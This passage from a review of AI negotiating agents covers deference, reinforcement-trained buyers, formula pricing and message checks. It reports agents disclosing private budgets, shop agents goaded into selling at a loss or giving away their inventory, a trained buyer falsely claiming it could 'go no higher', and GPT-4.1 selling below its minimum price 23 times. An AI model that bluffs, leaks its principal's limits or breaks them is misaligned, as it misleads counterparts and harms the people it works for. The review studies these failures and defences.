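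Telling agents to bargain hard had little apparent effect on prices in Project Deal. If the agents had been losing money by being deferential, such instructions should have recovered some of it. One participant told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted to seem nice to colleagues. Sellers with aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After accounting for this, the difference shrank to about $1, which could be chance. Buyers with aggressive instructions paid about the same as everyone else.

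The agents did follow other instructions. One participant asked for the style of "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and the agent used it in every listing. But participants chose their own instructions, and Claude decided afterwards which ones counted as aggressive. Project Swap was a better test because Anthropic varied the models and the instructions, and re-ran every trading floor dozens of times. The model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

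Some agents also showed signs of real deference. Zhu, Sun and colleagues gave some buyers a budget 20% above the retail price and told them not to reveal it unless necessary, but many revealed it when the seller asked. Sellers then based their offers on that figure, and some buyers accepted prices above retail without objecting. Giving up private information on request, for nothing in return, fits the definition of deference well. The newer models in the study, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3, never overpaid in this way.

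Announcing a budget does less harm if it tells the counterpart nothing new. In Project Deal, an Opus agent wrote that it had up to $100 for a bicycle, which was everyone's starting budget. The seller, also an Opus agent, asked for about $75, and they settled on $65.

Buyers with larger budgets also got smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the highest and lowest budgets. Zhu, Sun and colleagues attribute this to buyers accepting any price within their budget instead of bargaining for a better one. Part of the gap is arithmetic, since a buyer whose budget is below the retail price needs a discount to make a deal without overspending. The rest suggests that some agents treat a limit as a target, as Deng and colleagues' early agents did, and would overpay even without pressure from the seller.

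To isolate the effect of deference, an experiment must keep the agent and the offers the same and change only the pressure. TERMS-Bench did roughly this, and the effect of wording was at most 6 percentage points of the surplus, about a third of the gap between Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. None of the market experiments made this comparison, but the TERMS-Bench result suggests that a principal loses considerably more by using a weaker model than by using one that yields to a particular tone.

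### Customers who push

Pressure may have a much larger effect when people apply it deliberately and persistently. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money. According to Anthropic's later report, *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), mischievous employees goaded the agent into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

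This looks like deference, because the agent gave in to pressure from customers without getting anything in return. However, it also passed up an easy profit on Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. Nobody had pressed it to do that, so at least some of its losses came from poor business judgement.

The problem persists in newer experiments. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that *Wall Street Journal* journalists talked an AI shop agent into giving away its entire inventory, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. Pricing errors alone would not explain giving everything away.

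Both shops had an audience that enjoyed making the agent fail, and neither had a comparison group of customers who asked for a discount once and then stopped. The two cases show that persistent people can get an agent to give up nearly everything, but not how often ordinary customers would succeed. Customers also have an advantage that a rival firm's negotiating agent lacks. A shop agent is supposed to serve its customers as well as bargain with them, so a model that learned to please its users may treat a customer's demand for a discount as a request from someone it works for.

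## Ways to make a negotiator harder to exploit

A firm can retrain the model behind its negotiating agent, leave pricing decisions to ordinary software, check the agent's messages before they go out, or improve its prompt. Most of these defences make the agent hold out longer, so it tends to lose some deals.

### Training a buyer for its own profit

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* trained a buyer by scoring it only on how much money it saved. The buyer, a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, bargained over 802 Amazon products with a seller that ran on a copy of the same model without this training. Each side knew only its own price limit, and the talks lasted at most six rounds. Software stopped the seller from selling below cost, so the buyer couldn't profit from that mistake.

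For a deal at price *p*, a buyer with budget *b* facing a seller with cost *s* received a reward of

(*b* − *p*) / |*b* − *s*|.

When a deal could suit both sides, the buyer's reward was its share of the surplus. If the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, any deal gave a negative reward. Failed talks scored 0, and an offer above the budget ended the talks and scored −1. Software can calculate these rewards, so the buyer gained nothing by sounding agreeable to a human rater.

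The training ran for 60 updates of 512 negotiations each. At first the buyer opened close to its budget, but over the first 12 updates it learned to open much lower. Its bids then became so low that many talks failed, and its average reward stalled from about the 12th to the 20th update. The buyer then raised its opening bids slightly, and its deal rate recovered. After about the 30th update, it lowered its opening bids again but still made deals in about 90% of negotiations.

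The trained and untrained buyers each had a budget of $56 for a cologne that was listed at $70 and cost the seller $23.24. The untrained buyer bid $50, then offered $56, calling it "my max budget", and the seller accepted. The trained buyer bid $10, $25 and $30, said it could "go no higher", and paid $30, which gave it 79% of the surplus.

The researchers credit the later gains to persuasion, but this example can be explained with little of it. The seller had said in its first reply that it couldn't go below $30, so the buyer may just have learned how this seller behaves. A test with neutral messages could have separated the two explanations. The buyer's claim that it could go no higher was also false. Training for profit can teach an agent to bluff, as it taught Piche and colleagues' agent to misstate the rules, and some principals won't want their agents to do that.

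On 128 new products, the trained buyer's average reward was 0.77, compared with 0.01 before training and 0.40 for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning. The trained buyer and GPT-5.4 both made deals about 92% of the time. After training, the buyer's offers above the budget fell from 10.4% of cases to 0.1%.

### Does the training carry over to hostile sellers?

The researchers then told the seller to beg, insult the buyer, or refuse almost every offer. The table compares the trained buyer with GPT-5.4.

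| Seller | Trained buyer's share of the gain | GPT-5.4's share | Trained buyer's deal rate | GPT-5.4's deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begging | 0.699 | 0.419 | 77% | 89% |
| Insulting | 0.501 | 0.139 | 73% | 64% |
| Unyielding | 0.133 | 0.016 | 40% | 7% |

The trained buyer did better against all three, but the size of its lead is uncertain. The paper's appendix lists GPT-5.4's share as 0.238 against insulting sellers and 0.034 against unyielding ones. By those figures, the trained buyer's share was about twice as large as GPT-5.4's against insulting sellers and four times as large against unyielding ones, rather than nearly four and eight times.

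Against unyielding sellers, the trained buyer earned more than GPT-5.4 because it made six times as many deals. Its terms were apparently worse, since it kept about a third of the gain in each deal and GPT-5.4 kept about half. This comparison is based on counting failed talks as zero in the paper's averages. The paper defines the averages as covering only completed deals, but most of the rewards it reports would then be impossibly high.

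These tests are weak evidence of robustness to new opponents. Each hostile seller was the same Qwen model the buyer had trained against, with a short paragraph added to its prompt. GPT-5.4 was the only new model to play the seller, and the trained buyer's reward fell to 0.41 and its deal rate to 75% against it. That reward was still more than twice the 0.18 that GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer against a copy of itself, so some of the skill transferred. But none of the sellers was trained against this buyer. An opponent that was, like the ones Piche and colleagues trained, might find weaknesses that a seller prompted to beg would not.

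### Imitation followed by reinforcement

Training for profit can also make a negotiator softer. Bergemann and colleagues at Yale trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in two stages. The models first learned to imitate transcripts in which DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself. They then went through reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. These are some of the results against GPT-4.1:

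| | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's surplus share | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 8B buyer's deal rate | 53.5% | 69.8% | 69.8% |
| 14B seller's deal rate | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 8B seller's sales when no price could suit both sides | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |

Imitation training taught the models to hold out for better deals. It raised their surplus shares by 15 to 40 percentage points, including against o3-mini, which was not used in their training. The gains were largest where the buyer had previously done worst. On the cheapest fifth of items, the 8B buyer's share against o3-mini rose from 1.8% to 31.5%.

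Imitation training usually led to fewer deals. The 14B seller lost half of its sales, and since sellers' shares after imitation were no higher than 68% in any price group, it earned at most about 34% of the possible surplus overall, compared with 38% before training. The 8B buyer instead closed more deals, because imitation also taught it to negotiate more coherently.

Reinforcement learning recovered the lost deals but returned the surplus shares to about where they had started. The researchers blame the reward, which gave up to 1.5 points for well-formed messages and consistent offers and up to 1 point for the surplus share. Walking away and accepting a deal worse than no deal both earned zero for surplus share. The reward therefore gave a seller with a limit of 60 no reason to walk away rather than sell at 50 to a buyer who would pay no more.

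When a good deal was possible, the reward could also favour giving in. Suppose a seller that demands 70% of the surplus gets it half the time, while a seller that settles for 40% always makes a deal. The first averages 35% of the surplus and the second 40%. Reinforcement learning will favour the second, and so should the principal if failed talks are worth nothing. After training, the 14B seller earned about 40% of the possible surplus, slightly more than before.

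This explanation doesn't fit the 8B buyer. Its deal rate stayed the same after reinforcement learning while its share halved, so the part of its reward that depended on price must have fallen too. The points for well-formed messages may have hidden the loss. The 30B buyer also received no reward for failed talks, yet it learned to hold out. Its opponent was an ordinary Qwen model, which may have accepted low bids more often than GPT-4.1 did, and that would have made holding out more rewarding.

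A penalty for breaking limits probably explains why training made one negotiator keep to its limit and another make more bad deals. The 30-billion-parameter buyer was trained with such a penalty and nearly stopped exceeding its budget. The Yale models were trained without one, and reinforcement learning raised the 8B seller's bad sales against o3-mini from 0.25% to 6.5%. Training can also encourage reciprocity, as Advantage Alignment does, but that helps mainly when the two sides will deal with each other again.

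### Letting a formula set the price

Pleading can't change a price if the software that sets it never reads the messages. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, designed such a system for freight brokers, who pay carriers to move goods. A formula chooses every offer, and a language model only turns the number into a sentence. In round *t* of *T*, the broker offers

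floor + (*t*/*T*)^(1/*β*) × (target − floor).

The floor is the lowest price in the firm's range and the target is what it hopes to pay. The system sets *β* to 3 divided by the gap between them, measured as a percentage of the floor. With a floor of $2,000 and a target of $2,040, the gap is 2% and *β* is 1.5. By round 5 of 10, the broker has given up 63% of its room to concede. With a target of $2,200, the gap is 10%, *β* is 0.3, and the broker has given up only 10% by the same round. The broker therefore concedes faster when it has less money to gain by holding out.

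A freight firm may also change its target during the talks, for example because fuel prices have jumped. The new curve could then produce an offer below the broker's last one, which a carrier would take as bad faith. The system either repeats its last offer or continues from the matching point on the new curve, so it never takes an offer back.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the formula with a broker run entirely by a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model, testing both against scripted carriers. The formula made deals in 64% of negotiations and saved 69% of the price range per deal. The language model made deals in 70% and saved 64%. If a failed negotiation counts as no saving, both saved about 45% overall. The formula was cheaper to run and easier to audit. It never took back an offer, while the language model did so 2.6 times per negotiation.

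The formula made deals with the toughest carrier, the "Hardliner", in only 4.4% of cases, compared with 32.9% for the language model. The Hardliner walked out if the broker hadn't moved 60% of the way up the price range by round 8, but the researchers had set the original target at the midpoint. Unless the target rose during the talks, the formula couldn't have offered enough at any pace, so its rigid timetable may not have been the main reason for its low deal rate.

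When a language model played the Hardliner, the formula made deals in 52.9% of cases. The researchers suggest that language models given a tough persona take less extreme positions than scripts do, which is another reason for caution about tests that rely on personas. The unyielding Qwen sellers were still tough, though, and only the trained buyer made deals with them more than about 8% of the time.

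A formula is also predictable, so a carrier that knows the formula can wait for the last offer. When carriers barely moved until round 7, the broker's savings were 67% of the range, compared with 81% for cooperative carriers. But the loss is limited, because the formula never offers more than the target, however long the carrier waits.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a firm could switch language models without affecting the results, but their test against language-model carriers used message templates, so it didn't check this claim. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* gives some reason to doubt it. The paper tested an older scheme that raises a buyer's offers in equal steps from 50% to 100% of its budget while a language model writes the messages. With DeepSeek-V3.2 selling a single product, buyers on this schedule made deals in 36% of cases on average, compared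 with 96% when the models chose their own offers. On the same schedule, the rate was 5% when OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote the buyer's messages and 77% when Gemini 3 Flash did.

### Nine programs and nine language models

Formulas are only one alternative to a language model. In a tournament published in November 2026, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues entered nine programs as both carriers and shippers in their simulated freight market. Two followed fixed rules, one searched over guesses about the counterpart's limit, two calculated the offer with the highest expected payoff, two imitated one of those calculating programs, and two used reinforcement learning. These are the results for five of them as carriers when neither side was scarce. The margin is the average difference between the price and the route's reference price, with unmatched carriers scoring zero.

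| Carrier | Found a match | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator of the calculating program | 79% | $98 |
| Reinforcement learning, trained without rivals | 62% | $90 |
| Calculating program | 80% | $84 |
| Reinforcement learning, trained with rivals | 92% | $29 |
| Fixed rules | 93% | −$46 |

The top three were statistically tied. The fixed-rule carrier found the most matches and lost the most money, so a high match rate was again a poor sign of good bargaining. The same rules ranked second of nine among shippers, but eight of the nine earned similar amounts. Fixed rules aren't necessarily weak, but rules that work for a buyer may fail for a seller.

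Training against competition can teach an agent to give in. The agent trained with rivals lost 0.5 points if it failed to make a deal and 0.15 if it made one but its counterpart chose a rival. As a shipper, it learned to open at about 94% of the most it could pay, and its counterpart accepted at once. It averaged $788 in profit, while the others made at least $1,039. The researchers blame an input that described the agent's other negotiations and never varied in training. The penalties seem at least as likely a cause, because they made losing a deal much worse than making a poor one.

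Nine language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, also competed in smaller markets. They lost 32 of 36 comparisons against the calculating program and its best imitator, and won none. They did better against the fixed rules, winning 4 of 18 comparisons and losing 10. Two of those wins came from models that rarely made a deal, and so scored zero while the fixed-rule carrier lost money.

These results provide little evidence about current frontier models, because all nine models tested were older and ran on one workstation. The largest version of DeepSeek-R1 found a match only 2.5% of the time because it kept hitting a 90-second time limit. Llama 3.3 70B earned an average profit of $1,264, the highest of any shipper in these markets, though its lead could be due to chance. The tournament is better evidence that a small language model shouldn't choose its own prices when an ordinary program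 can.

### Checking messages before they go out

A firm can also leave the bargaining to the model and have software check every offer against the principal's limit. The freight tournament did this. An agent that offered a price outside its limit forfeited the negotiation, though the language models could retry an illegal move twice.

Such a check stops the worst deals but not poor deals within the limit. The fixed-rule carrier, for example, lost money without ever breaking its limit. The check can also penalize an agent for clumsy errors. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 lost a negotiation after trying to accept an offer three times in a row with the same formatting mistake.

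Albayaydh and Zhao propose checks in the protocol that carries messages between agents. Their software returns a message to its sender if the message breaks a firm rule, such as the order of turns, or if the agents claim more than 100% of something between them. If an agent makes an offer that is worse for itself than its last one, the software forwards the offer with a warning. This comes close to detecting deference, but ordinary concessions would also trigger the warning.

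Their published rules don't cover private price limits. A checker between the two parties would have to know both sides' limits to enforce them, so it makes more sense for each principal to check its own.

In 30 negotiations per condition, the checks made results more consistent but not clearly better. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average total gain rose from 76% to 78% of the maximum, and its standard deviation fell from 15 to 8 percentage points. For Llama 4 Scout, the average fell from 83.5% to 82.8%, and the standard deviation also fell slightly. These gains are totals for both sides, so they don't show whether the checks protected either agent from the other.

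A seller with several buyers could replace haggling with a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Each buyer then does best by bidding what the item is worth to it, and nobody can gain by pressuring it. Albayaydh and Zhao tested such an auction with three agents, where the item was worth 90 to one and less to the other two. The agent that valued the item most won every time. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions, but Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100. If it had bid 100 and a rival had bid 95, it would have paid 95 for an item worth 90.

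### What prompts have achieved

Prompts are the cheapest defence, and they work best when they give the agent something specific to calculate. The MERIT prompt gives a buyer this formula and tells it to get the highest score it can:

1.01 × surplus share + 0.88 × price reduction + 1.10 × product match.

The price reduction is the fall from the seller's opening price, divided by the gap between that price and the seller's cost. The product match measures how similar the purchase is to what the buyer wanted. The researchers chose the weights to fit people's judgements about which of two negotiations was better.

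The buyer doesn't know the seller's cost, so it has to estimate that cost and revise the estimate as the seller concedes. One buyer inferred from a concession that the seller's cost was "probably closer to $400". With an ordinary prompt, the same model planned to "feign disinterest". Estimating the cost may also reduce the influence of a high opening price, because it gives the buyer another number to bargain from.

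Six buyers used the prompt in single-product negotiations against DeepSeek-V3.2. Their average score rose from 1.58 to 1.75 out of about 3, while their deal rate stayed at about 96%. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from lower prices, and was probably worth 10 percentage points of surplus or slightly more. However, the prompt contained the scoring formula. Any single-product purchase within budget also earned at least 1.1 points, so the scoring is generous to buyers that accept poor terms. The sellers could lie, but they had not been trained to exploit the buyer.

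Other studies show how much the effect of a prompt depends on what it asks for:

| Study | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bergemann and colleagues | Check the limit before every decision | Very few broken limits, except by sellers facing o3 |
| Takenami and colleagues | Expect the seller to open high | Recovered between a sixth and half of the loss |
| Cosentino and colleagues | Plan a trade before each offer | No more efficient, and possibly more failed talks |
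| Sarker and colleagues | Use trust ratings in a specified way | Up to 23 percentage points more agreement |
| Piche and colleagues | Play tit-for-tat | Worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in two richer games |

Telling an agent to be tough seems to help less than giving it more detailed strategic advice. Hard-bargaining instructions had little apparent effect on prices in Project Deal, whereas more detailed advice reduced blatant mistakes in the Michigan study.

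An agent also may not follow its prompt. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 below its own minimum price 23 times. Software that checked each price against that minimum would have blocked all 23 sales.
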